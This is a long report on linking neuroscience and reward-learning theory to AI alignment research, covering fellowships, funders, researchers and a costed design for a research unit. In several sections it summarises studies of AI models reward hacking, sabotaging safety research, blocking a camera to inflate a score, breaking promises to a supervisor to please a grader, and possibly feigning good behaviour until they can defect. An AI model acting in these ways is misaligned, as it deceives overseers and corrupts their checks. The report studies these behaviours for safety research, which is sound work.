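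The organisation behind it has renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. This year it also advertised two-year postdocs at the Fields Institute in Toronto, but those are for mathematicians. An established neuroscientist could apply to its affiliate programme, which the organisation says provides 6 to 12 months of support at $6,000 to $10,000 a month. The programme is probably the closest equivalent to a Swartz fellowship, though it does not place the affiliate in a host laboratory.

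MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, is much larger. It has 631 alumni and pays $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing and a computing budget. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the summer cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and each fellow could expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. That minimum adds up to only 12 hours, although many mentors give more and research managers also meet most fellows weekly. Fellows can then apply to extend for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who apply are accepted. The longest extension brings the total to about 15 months, which starts to resemble a short postdoc.

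Its admissions formula works against people from distant fields. In the main technical track, MATS scored last summer's applicants as

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

and multiplied the research score by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Suppose a neuroscientist scores 90 out of 100 for research skills. That contributes 45 points if the experience is directly relevant, but only 27 if it is distant. Making up the 18 points would take another 51 points in technical execution, half of which is machine-learning engineering. A neuroscientist applying to study the inside of models might count as adjacent and lose much less. The formula makes sense for choosing people who will be productive within 12 weeks, but an experimentalist who needs quick results from a grant has the same reason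 not to hire a physicist.

MATS has mostly trained people near the start of their careers. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, only 20% of respondents had a doctorate. MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Most of them presumably wanted such a job when they applied, so the figure does not show how many careers the programme changed.

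Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% have joined the company. Applicants don't need a doctorate or experience in machine learning, and the backgrounds Anthropic names are physics, mathematics, computer science, cybersecurity and "other quantitative" subjects. It offered this year's May and July cohorts $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. A neuroscientist who can program would work on questions that Anthropic's researchers propose and earn over five times the PIBBSS stipend, but without the free housing.

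The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives grants to research groups. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards from its Alignment Project in February, after more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The 60 projects share £27 million, which would average about £450,000 each. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany reports that one grant pays five researchers for two years to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.

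| Programme | Length | Pay or grant | Size | Reported outcome | Brain scientists invited by name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | $3,000 a month and housing | About 20 a cohort | Jobs listed, no percentage | Yes |
| MATS | 12 weeks, often extended | $6,400 a month and housing | 120 last summer | 75% of earlier alumni in the field | No, but all backgrounds may apply |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Over 200 so far | Over 65% published | No |
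| Alignment Project | Varies by grant | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 projects | Too early to tell | Yes, for cognitive science |

None of the four seems to publish how many of its people came from neuroscience. The Alignment Project has also been hard to plan around. In February, AISI said applications for a second round would open in the summer, but it now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

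### Studying the people who supervise AI

The Alignment Project has a definite use for cognitive scientists, but that use has little to do with dopamine. Companies train models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. AISI's *Cognitive Science* is about how to limit the damage when those people are biased, tired or less expert than the model.

Many questions in AI alignment are ordinary experimental psychology. Examples include whether a developer should give more weight to more confident raters, whether raters judge better after discussing a case with each other, and how someone checking an AI's work for sabotage can stay alert when nearly all of it is fine.

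Other questions concern debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which one is right. In early trials with human debaters, a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language or an argument whose flaw was too hard to find. Researchers have since designed a version that should, in theory, avoid the hidden-flaw problem, and AISI wants someone to test it with people.

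A psychologist could do this work without first becoming a machine-learning engineer. If the results changed how companies collect judgements, cognitive science would have changed AI practice by a more direct route than waiting for brain research to produce a new algorithm.

### The neuroscience roadmap and its funders

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using brain research itself. Its co-authors include the neuroscientists Anthony Zador and Marcelo Mattar. The paper examines eight proposals, many of which had previously existed only in blog posts, white papers and short talks. Several would copy something brains do well, by modelling the senses, simulating a whole brain and body, or building detailed models of neurons or of human reasoning. Others are to fine-tune AI on brain recordings, repeat in training some of the stages through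 which evolution shaped social behaviour, and use neuroscientists' methods to look inside AI systems.

The proposal closest to the dopamine work is to infer the brain's own reward functions, meaning whatever in the brain determines which outcomes count as good. The juice example shows one way this could go wrong. After full learning, the prediction error is 1 at the cue and 0 at the juice, so anyone who mistook the dopamine signal for the reward would conclude that the monkey wanted the light and was indifferent to the juice. To recover the reward, one has to undo the subtraction:

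r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

This gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the juice and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the cue. But the calculation requires both the animal's predictions and its errors, and nobody has measured either for most of what people care about.

People are also an odd model for safety, since they start wars and deceive each other. Mineault and colleagues accept this and recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. They also prefer work that improves safety without making AI much more capable. Some of the largest new funding is hard to judge by that standard.

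That money comes from the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation. Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Two months later, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced over $1 billion for the coming decade, though the two sums may overlap. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. George, who came from DeepMind, and Tsao are supposed to work closely, with findings about the brain guiding the engineering and engineering problems suggesting new experiments.

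Astera's brain and AI work is an explicit attempt at two-way exchange, and its promised funding would run for longer than DeepMind's neuroscience team lasted. But its main purpose is to build AGI, with safety as one of several hoped-for benefits. A critic could reasonably say that a more capable brain-like system would make alignment more urgent before making it easier. Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, also runs both divisions, so the work depends heavily on one person's judgement. McCaleb and Chou reorganised the institute this February after five years of trying different approaches (*Sharpening Astera's focus*, 2026).

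Money specifically for neuroscience and AI safety is much scarcer. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, gives about $5 million a year across four areas of AI safety, one of which is neurotechnology. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* covers neuroscience tools for interpreting AI and more speculative projects, such as simulated modules for empathy.

These efforts have not yet joined the two fields. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), based on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened last year, describes neuroscience and AI as "only loosely interconnected" and calls for a new generation of researchers trained in both.

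### Steven Byrnes and the brain's social instincts

Steven Byrnes has worked full-time for years on what the brain's reward system implies for alignment. According to the Foresight Institute page *Steven Byrnes*, he earned a physics doctorate from Berkeley, then worked as a physicist in universities and industry. He is now a research fellow at Astera and publishes mainly on online forums.

Byrnes starts from the idea that much of the brain learns from scratch, while older structures, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate drives that reward some things and punish others. If engineers build an AGI that learns in a similar way, they will have to write a replacement for those drives. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he argues that the wrong choice would produce a system indifferent to whether people live or die, and that nobody yet knows the right one. His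 main project, as he described it in *My AGI safety research* for 2024, was therefore to work out how the brain produces human social instincts, such as compassion and the wish to follow norms.

By the end of that year he had a sketch he was happy with, and he began trying to apply it. His *My AGI safety research* for 2025 compares the neuroscience to "zipping down a street" and trying to apply it to wading waist-deep through mud. He had every reason to hope that the transfer would be easy, so his account suggests that a good theory of human kindness might still leave most of the engineering problem unsolved.

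Byrnes has had as much freedom as Barto and Sutton had at Amherst, but no laboratory nearby. His online readers can find errors in his arguments but can't record from a hypothalamus, and so far no experimentalist seems to have given his theory the kind of support that Schultz's recordings gave TD learning.

### Who crossed over, and who still works in both

Matthew Botvinick, who led DeepMind's neuroscience team, is the most senior neuroscientist to have made the move. He now leads work on AI and the rule of law at Anthropic, according to iCivics' *Matthew Botvinick*. He is also a senior fellow at Yale Law School and has written a book on AI and political freedom. This work matters for how society governs AI, but it is not closely related to neuroscience.

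Jack Lindsey's path is closer to the dopamine story. He took his doctorate in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia, where he modelled dopamine and the striatum, and then joined Anthropic to study how language models work internally. He was first author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced how a model plans a rhyme before writing the line. The method resembles systems neuroscience in that researchers find an internal signal, form a hypothesis about what it does, then change it and watch the behaviour. But the work is about models, and brain researchers are not its main audience.

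Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, worked part-time at DeepMind and later became a research director at AISI, while continuing to publish on how people learn and make decisions. Shane Legg moved the other way, from AI to the Gatsby Unit, before co-founding DeepMind. He co-authored a 2017 paper on using people's comparisons of a program's behaviour to train it. AISI now wants psychologists to improve the methods that grew out of this work.

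Patrick Mineault, who led the roadmap, has a neuroscience doctorate from McGill. Devcon's *Patrick Mineault* also lists jobs at Google, Meta and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, before he joined the Amaranth Foundation, which funds neuroscience.

| Person | First field | Main recent work | Still publishing in neuroscience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botvinick | Psychiatry and cognitive neuroscience | AI and the rule of law | Not as his main work |
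| Lindsey | Theoretical neuroscience | The inside of language models | Not as his main work |
| Summerfield | Cognitive neuroscience | Human learning, and AI's effects on people | Yes |
| Legg | AI | General AI and its safety | No |
| Mineault | Neuroscience | Neuroscience for AI and its safety | Yes, between the fields |

Five well-known people are a poor sample, but the pattern fits the incentives, since an alignment organisation hires a neuroscientist to work on AI and has little reason to fund papers about mice. So far, people have mostly moved from neuroscience to alignment and not back. This may be very good for alignment, as Hinton's training in psychology was for AI, without changing what neuroscientists do.

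Mattar can influence alignment without leaving neuroscience. He studies memory and planning at New York University, and AISI lists him as an expert adviser to the Alignment Project. An adviser does far less than a full-time researcher, but neuroscience loses almost none of his work.

### Better recordings, worse access

In some ways alignment researchers have far better data than Schultz had. Anyone with a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can record every artificial neuron at every step, whereas the original distributional theory of dopamine relied on recordings from 40 neurons. They can also rerun a trial exactly and copy the model as often as they like.

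Intervening is also much easier in a language model than in a brain. Neuroscientists had no convincing test of whether dopamine bursts cause learning until 2013. A researcher studying a language model can generate an attribution graph, a partial map of the internal steps that led to an answer, then alter a feature shown in the graph and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's fellows helped develop such a method and released it publicly, so outsiders can use it on the models it supports.

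Companies control the strongest models, and customers who use them over the internet can see their answers but not their internal activity. Anthropic tells even its own fellows to expect to work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. AISI offers its staff priority access to top models, which makes a government post unusually attractive for this kind of research.

To explain how models acquire values, researchers need the training records at least as much as the finished model. The records show what the developer rewarded, in what order, and how the model changed along the way. Studying a finished model without them is like recording from Schultz's monkeys without knowing how he had trained them. The Salk group could find Schultz's procedure and results in a journal. Some non-profit developers, notably the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish their training data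 and intermediate versions, but their models are weaker than the ones people worry about most.

### Looking for an equation as good as the TD error

The word "value" causes confusion because it means expected reward in TD learning, while in alignment a system's values are whatever it pursues, including in situations its training never covered. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) treats both brains and artificial agents as systems that learn values in the first sense, and leaves which values they ought to learn as a separate question. Even with a perfect theory of reward prediction, researchers would still need to work out what a model will do once nobody is rewarding it.

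The TD error was a good theory of dopamine partly because experiments could easily have shown it was wrong. Theories of how AI systems acquire values are not yet exact enough to test that way.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the behavioural selection model in 2025, and *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites it. The model treats training as a process that favours whatever motives lead to rewarded behaviour. An AI might behave well because it wants to help, because it wants the reward, or because it is waiting for a chance to do something else. If all three motives produce the same behaviour in training, selection cannot separate them. The model is useful for listing the possible motives, but it needs further assumptions to predict which one training will favour.

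A better theory would have to explain the results of an experiment at Anthropic. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewarded behaviour was much the same in both cases. Something like the learner's interpretation of the reward seems to matter here, and the TD error has no term for it.

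The closest thing to a sharp prediction comes from subliminal learning, which Anthropic's fellows studied. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if it shared the teacher's base model. Some simple mathematics explains why. Suppose the two start with identical parameters and the teacher's training moves them by a small amount d. The teacher's outputs then shift by about Jd, where J records how much each output responds to each parameter. A student that takes one small step towards those outputs changes its own parameters by

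s = η JᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = η |Jd|²

which can never be negative. Whatever the numbers are about, the student's step does not point away from the teacher's. A student with a different base model has a different J, so the guarantee disappears.

This is elegant, and experiments support it. But it predicts only the direction of change, for small steps, and not how strong the liking for owls will be. It also explains how one model acquires a trait from another, but not how the source model came to have it, which is the harder question.

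The Alignment Project is funding a more ambitious attempt by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. Ganguli trained in string theory before moving into theoretical neuroscience, much like the Sloan and Swartz fellows. Today's training methods may settle on any of many solutions, and nobody can predict which. Silverstein helped to develop a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and AISI reports that the pair will test whether this method can be used to steer training towards aligned solutions. If it can, researchers could at least estimate how likely each outcome is.

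Brain data is one candidate for the role that Schultz's recordings played. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training models on signals from the human brain's valuation regions. Researchers have used error signals from scalp electrodes to guide robots, but they have done little with the brain's richer value signals. Such data might help train a model, but it would not show how the model's values form.

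A more useful dataset would probably be a family of models that start out identical and differ in one feature of their training, with a public record of every reward and copies saved at frequent intervals. Researchers would test each copy in situations where possible motives lead to different choices. They could also adapt Kamin's blocking experiment. Suppose a model earns full reward for polite answers until it always gives them. The developer then starts to reward answers only if they are both polite and truthful, but uses questions the model already answers truthfully. Many training methods update a model based on the gap between the reward and its average. Here the gap is zero, so it follows from the algorithm that the model should learn nothing new about truthfulness. A theory of values would still have to predict whether the model by then cares about politeness or about pleasing its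 grader.

### Is there time?

The dopamine theory took about seven years from Montague's arrival at Salk to the 1997 article, and a Gatsby doctorate takes four. The AI Futures Project forecast in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A student who starts a doctorate next autumn would finish in 2031. If the forecast is right, a new generation of scientists trained in both reinforcement learning and neuroscience would probably arrive too late to contribute much.

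One approach is to retrain people who already have doctorates. A neuroscientist retraining in Cape Town this winter will finish in February, and anyone who starts at MATS in January and receives the longest extension should finish by about spring 2028. These people have already completed the part of their education that takes longest. A few months of retraining will not usually prepare them to contribute to machine learning, but it may be enough for the experiments on human supervision, which mainly require skills they already have.

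AI can also shorten the work. It can explain an unfamiliar literature and write analysis code, and an experiment on a small model may take an afternoon. Animal experiments will speed up much less, because a mouse still has to learn at its own pace. But Dayan and Montague were valuable because few people knew both literatures, and language models are trained on both. If AI becomes good at noticing that an algorithm in one field fits the data in another, the ability to make such connections will be much less rare. People who know both fields would still be needed to judge whether the match was real, especially if the AI proposing it were the system under study.

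The forecast may also be wrong. Before November, even the member of the AI Futures Project who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The forecast has since moved a long way in one update, and it may move back. Some funders are planning for a longer wait. Astera's commitments run for a decade, and the Amaranth Foundation, in text that Granted AI reproduces, hopes to speed up the roadmap's programme in under seven years. The summary *NeuroAI for AI safety* instead argues for pursuing all its directions at once because timelines may be short.

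Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25% chance that human alignment researchers will still be doing important work after 2031. A new doctorate would then be useful in one case out of four, while a four-month fellowship would be useful in nearly all of them. To match the fellowship, the doctorate would have to be about four times as valuable when it was useful, and it takes twelve times as long. That could still be true for an exceptional student, but most of the money available now would be better spent on neuroscientists or psychologists who have already finished training and can start on a definite question next month.

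## Designing an alignment research unit on these lines

A funder has much more control over how a research unit starts than over what it discovers. Someone has to choose a problem, hire the first people, decide how they will learn each other's fields, arrange access to models and animals, and settle how long the funding lasts and who judges the work. The problem of how the timing and source of reward shape what an animal or artificial agent comes to pursue can illustrate what each decision involves in practice.

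### Choosing a problem

A good first problem is one that neither field can settle alone and that the unit can get data on within months. The director can start from a puzzle about the brain, as Salk did, or from one about AI systems. A brain puzzle keeps the neuroscientists fully involved but may never matter to alignment, while with an AI puzzle they may end up as occasional advisers. Reward timing reduces both risks, because each field already has a working experiment and results it can't fully explain.

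In the animal experiment, a lever slides out beside a food cup for eight seconds and then retracts, and a sugar pellet drops into the cup whatever the rat does. Some rats, which psychologists call sign-trackers, still go to the lever and press it. Others, called goal-trackers, go straight to the cup.

Lesaint and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014). Their model combines planning with a form of TD learning that gives each object, such as the lever or the cup, a single value wherever the rat meets it. Between trials, a rat keeps checking the cup and finding it empty, so the cup loses value. The lever is out of reach then, so it keeps its value. Longer gaps between trials should therefore push rats towards the lever.

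Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019), in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, multiply the cup's value by (1 − u) after each gap, with u at 0.01 for a short gap and 0.1 for a long one. Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that each trial also moves the cup's value 3% of the way towards 1. The value at the start of a trial then settles at

V = 0.03(1 − u) / [1 − 0.97(1 − u)]

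which is about 0.75 with short gaps and 0.21 with long ones. The lever would settle at 1 in both cases. Cinotti and colleagues also found that a learner that only plans shows little or no effect of the gap, so the effect can reveal which kind of learning is at work.

In *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*, Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) tested the prediction with average gaps of 60 seconds for 7 rats and 120 seconds for 12. The long-gap rats spent about 15 seconds of each gap in the cup, compared with 7 seconds for the others, and they favoured the lever more. They also kept releasing extra dopamine when the pellet arrived, even after training, as the model predicts for a cup whose value keeps falling. However, the groups were small, and when each rat counts as one data point, the dopamine differences are significant only in a one-sided test. A new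 unit should therefore start by repeating the experiment with more rats.

The AI experiment needs only a simulated maze. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then put them in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. Training had not determined that choice, yet the agents were surprisingly consistent. Scores fitted to some of an agent's preferences predicted which object it favoured in about 90% of the remaining comparisons.

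When two successive goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. This resembles Kamin's blocking effect. Rescorla's work on animal learning partly inspired Brown and Young's explanation of what their agents learned. Brown and Young's code is public, so a unit could add gaps between rewards without starting from scratch.

The unit would add two objects to the maze, a dispenser that delivers the reward and a signal that appears only shortly before the reward arrives. Between rewards, the agent could visit the dispenser but would earn nothing there. After training, the researchers would place the signal and the dispenser at opposite ends of a new maze and see which one the agent approaches. For rats, the lever is the signal and the cup is the dispenser.

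The prediction for both is that a long gap increases pursuit of the signal, and that blocking access to the dispenser during the gap removes at least half of that increase. Half is only an illustration, but the unit should publish some threshold before it collects data.

| Condition | Pursuit of the signal if each object has one value | If the learner only plans | If the length of the gap itself matters |
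|---|---|---|---|
| Short gap, dispenser open | Low | Same in every condition | Low |
| Long gap, dispenser open | High | Same in every condition | High |
| Long gap, dispenser closed | Low | Same in every condition | High |

The prediction could fail in rats because the length of the gap matters in some other way. When Burke and colleagues left mice in the chamber for an extra 55 minutes without rewards, the mice still learned less from each reward than mice whose rewards came far apart. The prediction could fail in agents because a neural network can learn one value for the dispenser when the signal is on and another when it is off. Empty visits would then not affect what the agent does once the signal appears. If the prediction held in rats but not in agents, developers would know not to rely on the animal result when they design training.

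The source of reward needs its own tests. Mice seem to track each kind of reward separately. When Burke and colleagues gave mice free chocolate milk between widely spaced sugar trials, the mice still learned the sugar cue in about 12 trials, far fewer than mice that got sugar every minute needed.

In AI, the comparable question is whether reward should depend on results or on an overseer's judgement. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest r + γV(next). *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, replaces the second term with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In one test, an agent moved blocks in a simple grid while a camera recorded the score. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and score twice, but with MONA it did not. But MONA changes both the timing and the source of reward,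 and Farquhar and colleagues found that cheating over several steps could return if the overseer's approval depended on results. A research unit would therefore need to vary timing and source separately.

### Hiring the first pair

The natural pair for this problem is an experimentalist who has run conditioning studies in rats and a machine-learning researcher who has trained agents from scratch. Both should already have doctorates, because each has to teach the other and because AI may advance too quickly for a new student to finish in time.

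A director could pair two scientists at a similar career stage, with a senior scientist nearby who mostly leaves them alone. This is closer to what worked at Salk and Amherst than pairing a senior scientist with a junior one. A senior-junior pair makes it easier to raise money and win over a host laboratory, but the junior partner may hesitate to say that the senior one's favourite experiment is badly designed.

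Interviews would reveal little about how two people work together, so it would be better to pay a few candidates to spend a week designing the closed-cup experiment in pairs, then ask a specialist from each field to assess the designs. The week would cost very little compared with a bad hire.

Hiring only one pair is still a gamble. Two people from each field make 2 × 2 = 4 possible cross-field pairs, while five from each make 5 × 5 = 25. The same ten people spread over five sites, with one from each field at each site, would make only 5. Suppose, purely for illustration, that any pair has a 5% chance of finding something neither person would have found alone:

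chance of at least one success with 4 pairs = 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

chance of at least one success with 25 pairs = 1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

Real pairs are not independent, since one bad director can spoil all 25, and nobody can work closely with five new partners at once. But the arithmetic is a good reason to grow to about ten researchers at one site if the first pair goes well.

### Learning the other field

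Courses suit doctoral students, who can spend most of a year on them. Embedding suits people with doctorates, but the Sloan and Swartz centres moved them in only one direction. A first pair of researchers could instead trade places. The machine-learning researcher would spend three months running daily sessions in the rat laboratory, and the experimentalist would spend the next three months training agents.

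Each would learn things that a lecture might well leave out. In the 60-second group, Lee and colleagues' rats often checked the cup for about two seconds and then turned to the lever. A model that allows one choice per trial can't represent this, and someone who has watched the rats is less likely to build such a model. The experimentalist would see that many training methods respond only to differences in reward, so long stretches of unrewarded work may leave a language model unchanged. In that case, the rat result would not apply to the model.

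After six months, each partner should be able to write a criticism of the other's experimental design that a specialist in the other's field finds correct. This is a lower standard than contributing to both fields, but it is enough when each remains an expert in one. Students who join later could take courses in both subjects, as they do at the Gatsby Unit.

### Securing models and animals

The unit would study small maze agents first, because it can train thousands of them and keep every record. It would then study open-weight language models, which anyone can download. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment that a university could run, in which a language model trained on questions whose correct answer was always option A learned to seek option A instead of the right answer.

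Answering some questions requires a company's own records. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models pursue the approval of the automated grader that scores them in training. Good behavior isn't enough to show this either way, because a model whose goal is simply to help would usually behave the same way.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards honesty, and the other a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

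| Saved copy of OpenAI's o3 model, before safety training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Showing that sensitivity to the grader rose during this training run required access to OpenAI's saved copies. But Højmark and colleagues also trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests, and found that this raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points. An outside unit could repeat that experiment and use the same method to test whether the timing of reward affects a model's sensitivity to its grader.

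An access agreement should therefore provide copies saved at regular intervals and the reward records, and guarantee the right to publish unwelcome results after a fixed delay, such as 60 days. A director has the most bargaining power before the unit announces the partnership.

The unit should pay an existing laboratory to do the rat experiments, because building an animal facility would take years and require staff the unit does not otherwise need. The laboratory should already study reward, because the fellows in the Sloan and Swartz centres mostly took up their hosts' subjects. The hosts will also want something in return, such as joint authorship, a technician's salary and agents that help them choose their next experiment.

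### Setting the term and the budget

The evidence favours several years of freedom, but there is little evidence about decades, so a reasonable compromise is a ten-year plan with the first five years guaranteed and two years' notice of closure. The funder should also set aside four years of funding for each doctoral student on admission. Otherwise, a student who starts in year four would depend on a decision that isn't made until year five.

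The illustrative budget below is for a London unit with four senior researchers, eight postdoctoral fellows and twelve students. The senior salaries are the minimums in Imperial College London's *Payscale for Academic grades* from August 2026, and the student figures are the national minimums for 2026/27 in Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students*. The other figures, including the price of computing, are assumptions.

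| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two professors and two associate professors | £98,149 and £85,873 each, plus 30% for pensions and tax | £478,000 |
| Eight postdoctoral fellows | £50,000 each, plus 30% | £520,000 |
| Twelve students | £23,805 stipend and £5,238 fee each | £349,000 |
| Three support staff | £50,000 each, plus 30% | £195,000 |
| Computing | 16 high-end processors running all year at £2 an hour each | £280,000 |
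| Animal experiments | Payment to the host laboratory | £400,000 |
| Rent, travel and administration | 25% of everything above | £556,000 |
| Total | | £2,778,000 |

The new unit would cost about £28 million over ten years at constant prices. That is about 40% more than the Gatsby Unit's original ten-year grant, which is worth roughly £20 million today. The difference comes from computing and animals, without which the annual cost would fall to about £1.9 million. Each of the original Sloan centres received about £750,000 a year in today's money, assuming $1.33 to the pound, so the new unit would cost nearly four times as much per year as one of them.

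Pay is the weakest part of the budget. Anthropic's fellowship pays the equivalent of about £150,000 a year, three times the postdoctoral salary assumed here, and matching it for eight fellows would add about £1.3 million a year. The student stipend is also slightly below what the Gatsby Unit paid in 2021. A funder who wants strong mathematicians should probably raise both the salary and the stipend, even if it means hiring fewer people.

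A funder who doubts there is time for all this could start smaller, with a professor, the first pair, a technician, and a quarter of the computing and animal budgets. This would cost about £0.6 million a year. The funder could decide on the student places once the pair has a result.

### Choosing a host

| Host | Access to models | Pay | Freedom to publish | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Open models, and others by agreement | Lowest | High | Good while a core grant lasts |
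| AI company | Best | Highest | The company can delay or refuse | Depends on strategy |
| Government institute | Good, through agreements with companies | Usually in between | Good, except for confidential or security work | Depends on ministers and budgets |
| Independent non-profit | By agreement | Varies widely | High, unless an access agreement limits it | Depends on a few funders |

The choice of host also affects whom the unit can recruit, because many people with the right skills now work at AI companies and some are wondering whether to leave. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appealed to them publicly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He also rejects the argument that each company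 has to win the race because its rivals would be less careful.

Bengio was trying to recruit people as well as warn them. He founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that groups like it lack time and people. LawZero launched with $30 million from philanthropic donors, according to Fortune (2025). Bengio says Canada and Germany have now committed more than $200 million, so an independent host can grow quickly if governments support it.

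Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier to join METR, which evaluates AI systems independently. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety, and that the public cannot see what happens inside these companies. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

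There is also a good case for staying. Bengio concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that a company job teaches valuable skills, pays enough to fund riskier work later, and makes others more likely to listen to people after they leave. Staff can also speak out without leaving. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning. In the online discussion *Given the above, are there any lines of reasoning*, a critic doubts that anyone joining now could slow a company down from inside. A reply argues that improving the odds even from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible accomplishment for one person, which may be true, though that person would have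 no way of knowing they had done it.

For a unit like this one, whether a researcher should stay at an AI company depends on their work. Højmark and colleagues' study of o3 had co-authors at OpenAI, and if every safety-minded employee left, outside researchers would lose the collaborators who make such projects possible. Someone who trains maze agents and compares them with rats has much less reason to stay, because a company offers them little except pay.

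A unit working on the reward problem would therefore fit best at a university with a strong reward laboratory on the same site and a written agreement for access to company models. A government institute would be better if the unit planned to study only the most advanced models. A company would be the hardest host to justify, because it has no laboratory rats and its priorities can change within a few years, as DeepMind's neuroscientists found.

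### Spotting failure early

The most likely failure is a gradual drift towards engineering. An agent can finish training in an afternoon, while each of Lee and colleagues' rats needed ten daily sessions. The experimentalist will often be waiting for data while the other half of the unit has code to write, and helping with the code will feel useful. After a year or two, the experimentalist may have become another programmer, leaving nobody in the unit who thinks about animals. One remedy is to run the agents first and use the results to choose which single rat experiment is worth the wait.

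| Failure | Early sign | What the director can do |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scientists become ordinary engineers | None of them has designed or analysed an animal experiment for six months | Stop giving them general coding work |
| Analogies predict nothing | Drafts compare an agent with a dopamine neuron, but no result could count against the comparison | Require a dated prediction before each experiment |
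| Advice flows one way | Every change to a design in the past year came from the same field | Let the other field choose the next experiment |
| The host changes its priorities | Approval of papers slows, vacancies stay open, or computing goes to other teams | Invoke the notice period and look for a new host |

Empty analogies are hard for a unit's own researchers to spot because they are enjoyable to discuss. Comparing a language model that seeks its grader's approval to a rat pressing a lever is useful only if the comparison implies something measurable, for instance that a model trained with long stretches of unrewarded work will become more sensitive to its grader. That prediction will probably fail if the training method responds only to differences in reward, and the unit will then have learned where the analogy stops applying.

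One-way advice is easier to measure, because the unit can log each change to an experiment and who suggested it. If the machine-learning researchers have never changed a rat experiment, the unit is only giving them advice on animal learning, which may be useful but doesn't need a ten-year grant.

### Checks at one, three and five years

The reviewers should include a specialist from each field who has no stake in the unit, and the funder should write down in advance what would lead it to stop funding the unit.

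| Review | What the unit should have | What should worry the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | A published prediction with a threshold, signed access agreements, and a first pair who have each worked in the other's setting | The pair still describe the problem differently, or neither can say what would prove them wrong |
| Year three | Results from the closed-dispenser test in both rats and agents, whichever way they came out | Only the agent half is finished, or specialists in one field think the work is trivial |
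| Year five | A laboratory or developer outside the unit that has changed an experiment, a training method or a safety test because of the work | Citations and invitations, but nobody working differently |

Reviewers should not require important papers at the first review, since the Salk pair would not have met that requirement. They also should not count a failed prediction at year three against the unit if the test was fair and the researchers can say what they now believe instead.

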